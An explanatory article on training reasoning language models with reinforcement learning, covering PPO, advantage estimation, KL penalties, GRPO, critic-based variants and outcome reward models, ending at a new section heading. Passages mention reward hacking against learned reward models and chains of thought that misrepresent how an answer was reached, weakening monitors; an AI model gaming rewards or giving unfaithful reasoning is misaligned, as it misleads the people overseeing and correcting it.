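# Training language models to reason with reward models and PPO: rewards for correctness, efficiency, diversity and transparency

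## How a model is trained on its own reasoning

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a digit. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Since late 2024 they have put growing effort into a later stage, in which the model learns to work through a problem in writing before it answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a person or a computer program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores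 given to its own actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes the company's reasoning models as products of this kind of training.

Reinforcement learning has a vocabulary of its own, which Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, map onto language models. The model is the policy, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. An action is the choice of one token, and the state in which the policy makes that choice is the prompt plus everything written so far. A rollout is one complete response, sampled token by token. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

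$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the length of the response, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. The reward $R(x, y)$ is a number assigned to the rollout. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average reward over many prompts and rollouts as high as possible.

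The chain of thought is the part of a rollout before the final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, define it as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in ordinary language. They put eight worked examples before each question, and large models imitated the pattern without any additional training. One question asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6. A model replied 27 when the examples in its prompt gave only answers, but with worked examples it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, worked examples more than doubled the scores of the largest models tested.

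Two controls suggest why writing out the working helps. When the models wrote a row of dots in place of the working, or gave the working after the answer, they did about as well as with no working. So the steps had to have content and come before the answer; extra computing time alone was not enough. That makes the chain of thought a natural target for training.

### The training loop

Suppose the prompt is "Three pens cost £2. What do 12 pens cost?" The answer is £8. Suppose the policy produces the four solutions below, with lengths chosen for illustration.

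| Solution | Working | Answer | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 pens make 4 groups of three; 4 × £2 | £8 | 40 tokens |
| B | The same as A, followed by repeated checks | £8 | 200 tokens |
| C | 12 ÷ 3 = 6, then 6 + 2 = 8 | £8 | 60 tokens |
| D | Reaches the price that 12 pens would have at £2 each | £24 | 80 tokens |

Solution C contains two mistakes that happen to cancel out. It gets twelve divided by three wrong (the answer is four), and it adds the number of groups to the price instead of multiplying the two.

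Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarises the training as sampling several answers to each of several questions, taking gradient steps towards the correct ones, and repeating this with the same data. A gradient step is a small change to all the parameters in the direction that most improves the training objective. The scoring can be very simple. In *ReSyn* (2026), a verifier (a program that checks answers) gives each solution 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. In the pens example, the verifier only needs to find the final number and compare it with 8. A, B and C get 1 and D gets 0, so the update makes the first three more likely and D less likely. An algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) or its variant GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) determines the size of each change.

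In the basic form of the method, every token in a response receives the same reward, for example +1 if the response is correct and −1 if it is incorrect, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains. The false division in C therefore gets as much credit as the sound division in A.

The policy is never shown an example solution in this cycle. This is the main difference from supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce responses that somebody else wrote. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeek-R1* that human-written solutions are poor targets because they often leave out reflection and checking, and that imitation limits a model to the level of its examples. The team, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, tested the idea by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions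 with 16 responses per question. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew much longer, and the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, increasingly reconsidered its steps and explored alternatives, although the reward depended only on the final answer and the response's layout.

The loop can only strengthen what the policy already produces at least occasionally. If all 16 responses to a question are wrong, they all score zero, and the policy gets no signal about which to favor. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this shortage of reward is worst where a model has had no exposure to a subject or a style of reasoning. DeepSeek's starting model was well prepared, since Guo and colleagues report that its pretraining text included a great deal of mathematics and code, along with some web pages containing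 answers by OpenAI's models. In *Lecture 5* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert treats it as an open question whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or draws out those the model acquired in pretraining.

### From human preferences to checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on language models began with tasks that have no checkable answer. Researchers first used human feedback to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games, and then to train language models to summarise text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used human feedback to turn OpenAI's GPT-3, which continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed users' instructions.

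The InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good responses, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. The difference between two responses' scores represents the log odds that a labeller would prefer one to the other, so a response that scores one point higher would be preferred about 73% of the time. Finally, the team used PPO to adjust the policy to raise the reward model's score, minus a KL penalty that grew as the policy drifted from its starting point. Labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

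The score was still rough. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data about 70% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also state that the preferences were mostly those of their own labellers and researchers. Such preferences may be the best available basis for scoring an explanation of an economic concept, but a program can check the price of 12 pens by comparing the final number with 8. It will give a confident, well-written version of D no reward, though that version might win over a hurried labeller.

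From 2022 onwards, several groups had trained models by checking their answers. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tulu 3*, gave the approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and used it in training a general-purpose model. They kept the objective of preference training, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a checking function that gave 10 points for a correct response and zero otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems and instructions for which a program can test whether the response complies. The gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, and the 70-billion-parameter model, already near the maximum score, stayed at 93.5%. In a separate trial, adding a reward model's scores to the check gave noisier results than the check alone.

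Lambert recalls that the group first planned to call these "ground truth" rewards, but changed the name because a programming task can have many correct solutions, and a set of tests can verify any of them without a reference answer.

OpenAI's o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, showed what the method could achieve at a larger scale, and other developers adopted it. In March 2026, *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* called it the dominant way to train reasoning models after pretraining.

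Rewards can come from human judgement, a trained reward model or a program. Having people judge most responses directly would be too expensive. DeepSeek-R1-Zero alone produced about 5.3 million responses in training (10,400 steps of 512), each allowed to run to tens of thousands of tokens. Developers therefore usually train a reward model to imitate human judgement and use it to score the policy's responses. A program costs little to run and scores consistently, but it needs an answer it can check. For the full DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues used programs to score mathematics, code and logic, and reward models to score helpfulness and safety. Such combinations are now normal, and Lambert warns his students that the clean distinction between the two kinds of training is "pedagogical, but in practice rare".

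### What a good reward would distinguish

The answer to the pen problem can be checked, but the check gives solutions A, B and C the same score, even though a teacher marking all four solutions would grade those three differently.

Correctness is the obvious aim, and it separates D from the rest. But a model that can reason should produce sound working as well as the right number, and C has only the number. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had ended in correct answers on GSM8K and found two that got there by coincidence. That rate is low, but the model had not been trained against an answer check, so it is little evidence of how often this happens once a reward encourages it. A bad method tends to fail on other problems, which gives some protection. C adds where it should multiply, so its approach would price 30 pens at £12 instead of £20, and the verifier would mark that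 wrong. The protection is weaker for multiple-choice questions, where a guess is often right.

A is more efficient than B, which uses five times as many tokens to reach the same result. Rewarding only correct answers does not discourage this. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) reports that models trained mainly on final-answer rewards increasingly try out branches, revise steps and correct themselves, and Guo and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 still overthought simple questions. But R1-Zero showed the same habits as it improved on hard problems, so a reward for brevity has to remove B's unnecessary checks without removing those that catch real errors.

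Diversity is a property of a set of rollouts, so none of the four solutions has it alone. A and B use the same method, whereas a more varied policy would sometimes find the price of one pen, two-thirds of a pound, and multiply by 12. This method adds nothing on this problem, but on a harder one it may be the only one that works, and a policy that never tries it cannot earn a reward for it. C and D both differ from A, but difference alone is worth little.

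The last aim is transparency. A reader can find both of C's mistakes because the working is written out. If the policy had written only "£8", C would look exactly like A. Developers also rely on visible reasoning to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI, for example, runs monitors over everything GPT-6 Astra does inside the company, including its chains of thought. But clear working can mislead, because a policy that had memorised the answer could write out A's steps without having used them. Wei and colleagues claimed only that a chain of thought suggests how a model might have reached its answer.

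These aims conflict even in this small example. Any per-token penalty that ranks A above B also ranks C above B, because C is short and its answer is correct. A reader who prefers work that looks careful might rank B above A.

A problem common to all the rewards underlies these conflicts. Training requires a numerical reward, and the available numbers measure only proxies for the aims: a matching answer for sound reasoning, a token count for efficiency, and a grader's opinion for real clarity. Because the update depends only on the number, training moves the policy towards a higher reward even where the proxy and the aim differ, and longer training is likely to find more of these differences. Pan and colleagues attribute several known faults of trained reasoners, including a bias towards length and unfaithful explanations, to this tension between the proxy and true reasoning quality.

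Even when exact checks determined the reward, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues found that weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model let the policy move further away and usually lowered its average score across a broad set of tests. The danger is greater with learned reward models, because the policy can find responses that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking. For this reason, Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks. For general requests, they used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer training against them could lead to hacking.

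## How PPO turns a score into a change in the model

A reward usually arrives as one number at the end of a response. Before the training algorithm can adjust the policy, it has to estimate how much each token contributed to the result, which is called the credit assignment problem. PPO does this with a second model that predicts rewards, and it limits how far the policy moves on any one batch of data. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. On a language model, one round of PPO runs as follows.

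1. The policy writes a batch of responses, and a verifier or reward model scores them.
2. The critic, a second model, predicts at each token the reward that the response will end with.
3. The algorithm combines the scores and the predictions into an advantage for each token. The advantage is positive if the token turned out better than expected and negative if it turned out worse.
4. Several gradient steps make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely, within a limit.
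5. The critic trains on the same responses, and the updated policy writes new ones.

### The clipped objective

PPO builds on an older method, the policy gradient, which changes the parameters in this direction:

$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at position $t$, $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage of token $y_t$, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the tokens in the batch. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction of parameter change that makes that token more likely. The advantage scales this term, and a negative advantage reverses its direction.

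This estimate is valid for the policy that wrote the responses. After one gradient step the policy is slightly different, and Schulman and colleagues observed that repeated steps on the same data often caused destructively large changes. Long responses are expensive to generate, however, so there is good reason to use each batch more than once. PPO therefore tracks how far each token's probability has moved since the policy wrote it:

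$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

The ratio starts at 1. If a token had a probability of 0.30 when the policy wrote it and has 0.36 now, the ratio is 1.2. PPO maximises the following objective:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

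The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. With that value, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage increases the objective only until the ratio reaches 1.2. For a token with a negative advantage, lowering the probability increases the objective only until the ratio falls to 0.8. The minimum matters when the policy has moved in the wrong direction. If the ratio for a token with a positive advantage has dropped to 0.5, the unclipped term is the smaller one, so the full gradient still acts to raise the token's probability.

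Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability ratio beyond the limit, but the ratio can still exceed it. All tokens share the same parameters, so an update that makes one token more likely can also raise another token's ratio above 1.2.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring them on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The version with clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74. The version with neither averaged −0.39, mainly because training left the robot much worse than random on one task. The policies were small networks with two layers of 64 units, so these scores are weak evidence about language models.

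### The critic and generalised advantage estimation

The critic is usually a language model with a different final layer, one that outputs a single number instead of a probability for every token. That number, $V(s_t)$, is the reward the critic predicts from a partly written response. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, it is an estimate of the probability of success. Training reduces the squared error between the prediction and the reward that followed:

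$$L^{V}(\phi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V_\phi(s_t) - R_t\right)^2$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the critic's parameters and $R_t$ for the reward collected from position $t$ onwards.

The simplest estimate of a token's advantage is the change in the prediction from before the token to after it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The reward $r_t$ is zero except at the last token. The discount factor $\gamma$ can make later rewards count for less, but language-model training normally sets it to 1. If the predicted chance of success was 0.7 before a token and 0.3 after it, $\delta_t$ is −0.4.

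This estimate is only as good as the critic. An alternative is to wait for the actual reward and subtract $V(s_t)$. That gives the right gradient on average even when the critic is poor, but it is noisy, because each token's advantage then depends on the luck of everything written after it. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, offered a way to choose any point between the two:

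$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the changes in the prediction from the current token to the end, giving each one less weight the further away it is. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weight falls. At $\lambda = 0$, only the immediate change counts. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel out, leaving the actual reward minus $V(s_t)$. A lower $\lambda$ reduces noise but lets the critic's errors bias the result. The 2015 paper describes bias as more harmful than noise, because a larger sample reduces noise but not bias.

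For example, suppose solution C to the pen problem has three steps, each treated here as a single action. Suppose also that the critic predicts 0.5 before the first step, 0.7 before the second and 0.3 before the third. The answer is correct, so the final reward is 1.

| Step | Prediction before the step | Change, δ | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides to count groups of three | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.5 | 0.175 |
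| Writes 12 ÷ 3 = 6 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.05 |
| Adds 2 and answers £8 | 0.3 | +0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first step has an advantage of 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, and the division has an advantage of −0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = −0.05. The update therefore makes the false division slightly less likely, whereas with $\lambda = 1$ the division gets a positive advantage because the final answer is correct. The invalid addition gets the largest advantage in both cases because it led back to the correct answer. Even an accurate critic measures progress towards the reward rather than whether the reasoning is sound.

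### The KL penalty

Clipping compares the policy with its own state at the start of the current round. That reference point moves every round, so over thousands of rounds the policy can travel a long way. The KL penalty instead compares it with a fixed reference model, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. In the form that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives for PPO, each token's reward becomes

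$$r_t = r^{\text{score}}_t - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $r^{\text{score}}_t$ is the original reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A token that the policy now makes twice as likely as the reference model does costs $0.69\beta$. A token that has become less likely earns a small bonus, but the policy also writes such tokens less often. Averaged over the policy's own writing, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is never negative.

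The penalty is mainly a defence against reward hacking, and some developers leave it out when a program checks the answers.

### Why ordinary PPO failed on long reasoning

PPO worked for InstructGPT, whose responses were fairly short, but it failed when researchers applied it in the usual way to long chains of thought. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance studied this failure in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, using Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B. Soon after training began, the responses became much shorter and accuracy on AIME problems fell. The verifier scored only the final answer, regardless of length, so the team examined the advantages.

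One cause was that developers commonly initialised the critic as a copy of a trained reward model, since both models output a score for a piece of text. But a reward model learns to score complete responses, and it tends to give an unfinished one a low score because it is unfinished. As a critic, it therefore predicts a low reward near the beginning of a response and a higher one later, so almost every token appears to raise the expected reward. GAE adds up these false gains from each token to the end, so the earliest tokens accumulate the most. Yuan and colleagues found a strong correlation between a token's position and its advantage. The update favoured early tokens over later ones, and the policy learned to write shorter responses.

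The other cause was the usual setting of $\lambda = 0.95$. The final reward enters a token's advantage with a weight of $\lambda$ to the power of the distance between them, so at a distance of 100 tokens the weight is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. In the pen example, the weight would be about 0.14 for the first token of the 40-token solution A and about 0.00004 for the first token of the 200-token solution B. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, which makes the weight for early tokens even smaller. Almost all the rest of the advantage comes from the critic's own predictions. Ordinary PPO trains the critic toward its old prediction plus the advantage, so this target also comes mostly from the critic's own predictions. A critic that starts out wrong therefore gets little correction from real rewards over most of the response.

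The setting came from robot and game tasks, where rewards build up throughout an episode and the total varies a lot. A single reward at the end of a response is much less noisy, so Yuan and colleagues questioned whether the critic needed this protection against noise at all.

Their fix, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), makes two changes. Before reinforcement learning, the critic trains on responses from a frozen copy of the policy, with the final rewards as targets. During reinforcement learning, the algorithm uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets and a lower value for the policy's advantages. The lower value reduces noise, which helps the policy. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the policy scored 41.9% on AIME when its $\lambda$ was 0.99 and 29.4% when it was 1.

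With an 8,000-token limit, VC-PPO scored 41.9%, about 36 points higher than ordinary PPO, which scored 5.6%. GRPO, which has no critic, scored 35.8%. VC-PPO's best result came with a 16,000-token limit, where it scored 48.8% in the detailed comparison and GRPO scored 38.9%. Yuan and colleagues summarise the improvement as a rise from 5.6% to 49.0%, which compares ordinary PPO at the shorter limit with VC-PPO at the longer one.

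*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence for this diagnosis. It trained the same Qwen model with plain PPO and no KL penalty. Neither cause of the collapse was present, since the critic started from the base language model with a new output layer and $\lambda$ was 1 throughout. Responses grew longer and more accurate. The model outperformed the version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained with GRPO on AIME 2024, MATH500 (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), in a tenth of the training steps.

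The project used PPO unusually cautiously, however. Each batch held 64 responses to each of 128 problems, and the policy took exactly one gradient step on it. The ratio is always 1 when that step is computed, so clipping had no effect. Hu and colleagues therefore showed that essentially the policy gradient with a critic was sufficient.

### GRPO: an average in place of the critic

DeepSeek had already taken another route. A critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes up a great deal of memory and computing time, and it has to learn accurate predictions for every token from a reward that appears only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, which removes the critic. The policy writes a group of responses to the same problem, and their average reward serves as the expectation. The advantage of response $i$ is

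$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of responses in the group and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Every token in the response receives this same advantage.

For the four solutions to the pen problem, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.433.

| Solution | Reward | Reward minus mean | GRPO advantage |
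|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| B | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| C | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| D | 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |

(The sample standard deviation, which divides by $G - 1$, would give +0.5 and −1.5 instead.) The less common result gets the advantage furthest from zero. If only one of the four solutions had been correct, it would have received +1.73 and the others −0.58. A group whose responses are all correct or all wrong contributes nothing to this part of the update.

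The rest of GRPO closely follows PPO, with the same ratio and clipping. GRPO averages the objective over the tokens in each response, then over the responses in the group. Averaging within each response first creates a length-related bias. GRPO also puts the KL penalty in the objective instead of the reward. The penalty for each token is $u - \log u - 1$, where $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two models assign the token the same probability and positive otherwise.

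Lambert notes that GRPO needs two copies of the model in memory, the policy and the reference, while PPO needs three. GRPO also usually needs more responses per problem, because the advantage depends entirely on comparing responses within the group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per problem.

### What is lost without a critic

GRPO gives every part of a response the same value, so any sound steps at the start of D receive −1.73 along with the mistake that followed. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) point out in *GRPO-λ* that the group average estimates the expected reward only at the start of a response. After C has written "12 ÷ 3 = 6", the chance of reaching £8 is probably far below 0.75, but the calculation still uses 0.75. GRPO-λ weights tokens differently without bringing back the critic, and it improved average scores on five mathematics benchmarks by more than three points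 for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

GRPO nevertheless performed well from the start, which is surprising if accurate credit assignment matters as much as reinforcement learning theory suggests. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) explains this by the poor quality of PPO's critics. The critics' predictions were often far from the actual success rates on mathematics problems, and their rankings of alternative next steps were barely better than chance, so removing such a critic does little harm.

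To find out what accurate predictions would be worth, the VinePPO team used a convenient property of text. A program can return to any point in a response by giving the policy the text up to that point. VinePPO has the policy write several fresh continuations from there, and takes their average reward as the value:

$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k)$$

Here $\eta_1, \ldots, \eta_K$ are the continuations, which the algorithm uses only for this estimate. To save computation, it calculates one advantage per reasoning step and applies it to every token in the step. The rest of the algorithm is the same as PPO, so the comparison isolates the effect of better credit assignment. VinePPO beat both PPO and GRPO on GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Each round was generally slower because the model had to generate the continuations, but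 VinePPO reached the other methods' best accuracy up to three times faster in elapsed time.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps hardly change the chance of success. A few steps decide the outcome, but GRPO gives every step equal credit. The continuations take a lot of compute when responses run to tens of thousands of tokens, though, and a trained critic doesn't need them.

### The return of the critic

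*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from ByteDance, built on VC-PPO. It combined seven changes to PPO and raised the Qwen model's AIME 2024 score from 5 to 60.4. On the same base model, DeepSeek had reported 47 with GRPO, and DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, had reached 50. Removing the critic's advance training lowered VAPO's score to 11, and using a single $\lambda$ for the policy and the critic lowered it to 33.

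One of the changes adapts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length of the response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

where $l$ is the length in tokens and $\alpha$ is a constant. A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95 gives substantial weight to roughly the next 20 tokens. With VAPO's $\alpha$ of 0.05, the range is about 5% of the response, or 500 tokens in a response of 10,000. Returning to a fixed value cost 15 points. Several of the other changes came from GRPO and DAPO, including the practice of sampling many responses per problem, so the critic does not deserve all the credit for the lead over DAPO. But removing any of the three measures that concern the critic and $\lambda$ left VAPO below DAPO's score.

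*CVPO* (Jia, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), from Baidu, extends this line of work by adjusting a response's advantages according to how much the critic's predictions vary within the response. The researchers treat this variation as a sign of exploration, and they report better results than VAPO in mathematics.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, ran the largest test so far in *S3AC*. They argue that critics had been trained on the wrong examples. Only 5% of their 35-billion-parameter model's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct at the start of training, compared with 62% by step 1,600. A critic trained on the early responses therefore has very few examples of correct long solutions. To address this, S3AC trains its critic in advance on responses from policies of different strengths.

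The team also found that the critic's new output layer, with only 2,048 parameters, accounted for more than 99% of the squared size of the first ten gradients. Training software normally scales down the whole network's gradient when it exceeds a set size, so at the usual limit this one layer made nearly every update to the network smaller. S3AC starts the layer with very small values and raises the limit tenfold. During reinforcement learning, the critic has five times the policy's learning rate and makes two passes over each batch instead of one.

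Like VC-PPO, S3AC uses separate $\lambda$ values. It takes the length formula from VAPO but sets $\alpha = 1.5$, so that about half the weight of the final reward reaches even the first token. It replaces PPO's clipped objective with a variant, CISPO, that caps the ratio without setting a token's gradient to zero. It also uses the critic to choose problems. It combines the critic's prediction for the prompt alone with past results to estimate how often the policy will succeed, and favours problems with a success rate near one half.

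| Model and training | S3AC average | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 35B, eight responses per problem | 80.5 | 76.4 (modern GRPO variant) |
| 397B, eight responses per problem | 87.3 | 85.1 (modern GRPO variant) |
| 35B, one response per problem | 80.9 | 70.4 (REINFORCE++) |

The averages cover seven benchmarks at 35 billion parameters and five at 397 billion, and S3AC scored higher than the GRPO variant on every benchmark. The larger model did not use the method for choosing problems. A separate run at 35 billion without this method scored 79.0, so most of the gain over GRPO at that size did not depend on it.

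When the model generates only one response per problem, there are no other responses to the same problem to compare it with. REINFORCE++, which has no critic, compares each reward with the average over the whole batch, which mixes easy and hard problems. Models trained with it improved at first and then deteriorated, as did those trained with a similar method, FlashREINFORCE. S3AC, which has a critic, kept most of its gains. A critic can predict a low reward on a hard problem, so a failure there can be close to the prediction. Wrong answers earned −1 and correct ones +1, and among long failed responses, S3AC's average advantage was close to zero on hard problems and below −1 on easy ones.

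S3AC took 27–40% more time per policy update than the GRPO variant, and the main comparison gives the methods the same number of updates, not the same amount of time. Shen and colleagues did not systematically repeat runs to measure chance variation, and they did not test tasks in which a model uses tools over many turns. With 1.5-billion-parameter models, S3AC's gains were smaller, and FlashREINFORCE slightly outperformed it in one single-response comparison.

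Leading open models are still mostly trained without a critic. In October 2026, Shen and colleagues described GRPO and other critic-free methods as widely used for training reasoning with verifiable rewards, citing the reports on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi K2.5 and K3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 and Intern-S2-Preview. They also pointed to two 2026 methods, SAO and CompactionRL, that apply PPO with a critic to large models and sample one response per problem. Both are for agents that work through long tasks, where GRPO can't compute any advantages for a group until its slowest response is finished.

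## Rewarding the right final answer

PPO and GRPO both need a score. For reasoning, this is usually an outcome reward, which depends on the final answer. It can come from a rule, a trained reward model or a language model acting as a judge. Reward models and judges usually read the whole response, so the reasoning can influence their score, but they still give a single number at the end.

### Rules, reward models and judges

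A rule for mathematics extracts the final answer from a specified place, such as a box, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the answer key. A rule for programming runs the code against tests.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the outcome reward model. The OpenAI team had a GPT-3 model write 100 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, a dataset created for the project, and labelled a solution correct if its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, which they called a verifier, to predict the label from the problem and the solution. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the usual loss for such a model:

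$$L_{\text{ORM}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{y} \log r + (1-\hat{y}) \log (1-r)\right]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and $r$ is the predicted probability that the solution is correct. A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the solution is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong.

Cobbe and colleagues used these scores only at test time, not to train the solver. The solver wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and they submitted the one with the highest score. This improved performance about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Performance fell beyond 400 solutions per problem, an early example of over-optimisation. The team's explanation was that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

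Many requests have no correct answer to supply the label. Reward models for these learn from comparisons, as InstructGPT's did, usually through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\psi(x, y_w) - r_\psi(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

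The parameters $\psi$ belong to the reward model. The Bradley–Terry loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the choices that people actually made:

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\psi(x, y_w) - r_\psi(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the loss, so the scores can be used to rank responses but not to tell whether any of them is correct.

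A language model can also judge a response by writing an assessment that ends with a verdict. Developers give it either a reference answer to compare with the response or a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models that write out an assessment generally outperform those that output only a number, but cost more to run. Both kinds can lose accuracy when the subject, the difficulty or even the layout of the reasoning changes, especially those that output only a number.

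### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

*DeepSeek-R1* trained R1-Zero using only rules for the reward. One rule checked the answer, the other checked that the reasoning stood between the required markers, and their scores were added with equal weight. The KL penalty was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, and the team replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. After 8,200 steps they doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The finished model scored 77.9% on AIME with single answers and 86.7% when it submitted the most common of 16 answers to each problem.

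R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the full DeepSeek-R1, the team used four stages:

1. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style.
2. They ran reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, plus a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language.
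3. They sampled solutions from the resulting model, kept good ones, and fine-tuned on these together with examples of other tasks such as writing.
4. They ran reinforcement learning again, with rules for reasoning and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
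| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1444 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred responses) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

Most of the mathematical ability was therefore present after training with rules alone. The later stages mainly improved programming, instruction following and the quality of ordinary responses, but the science score fell. After the first stage, AIME accuracy was 59.0%, well below R1-Zero's. The team attributed this to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning in the second stage raised accuracy to 74.0%.

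### Right answers by wrong methods

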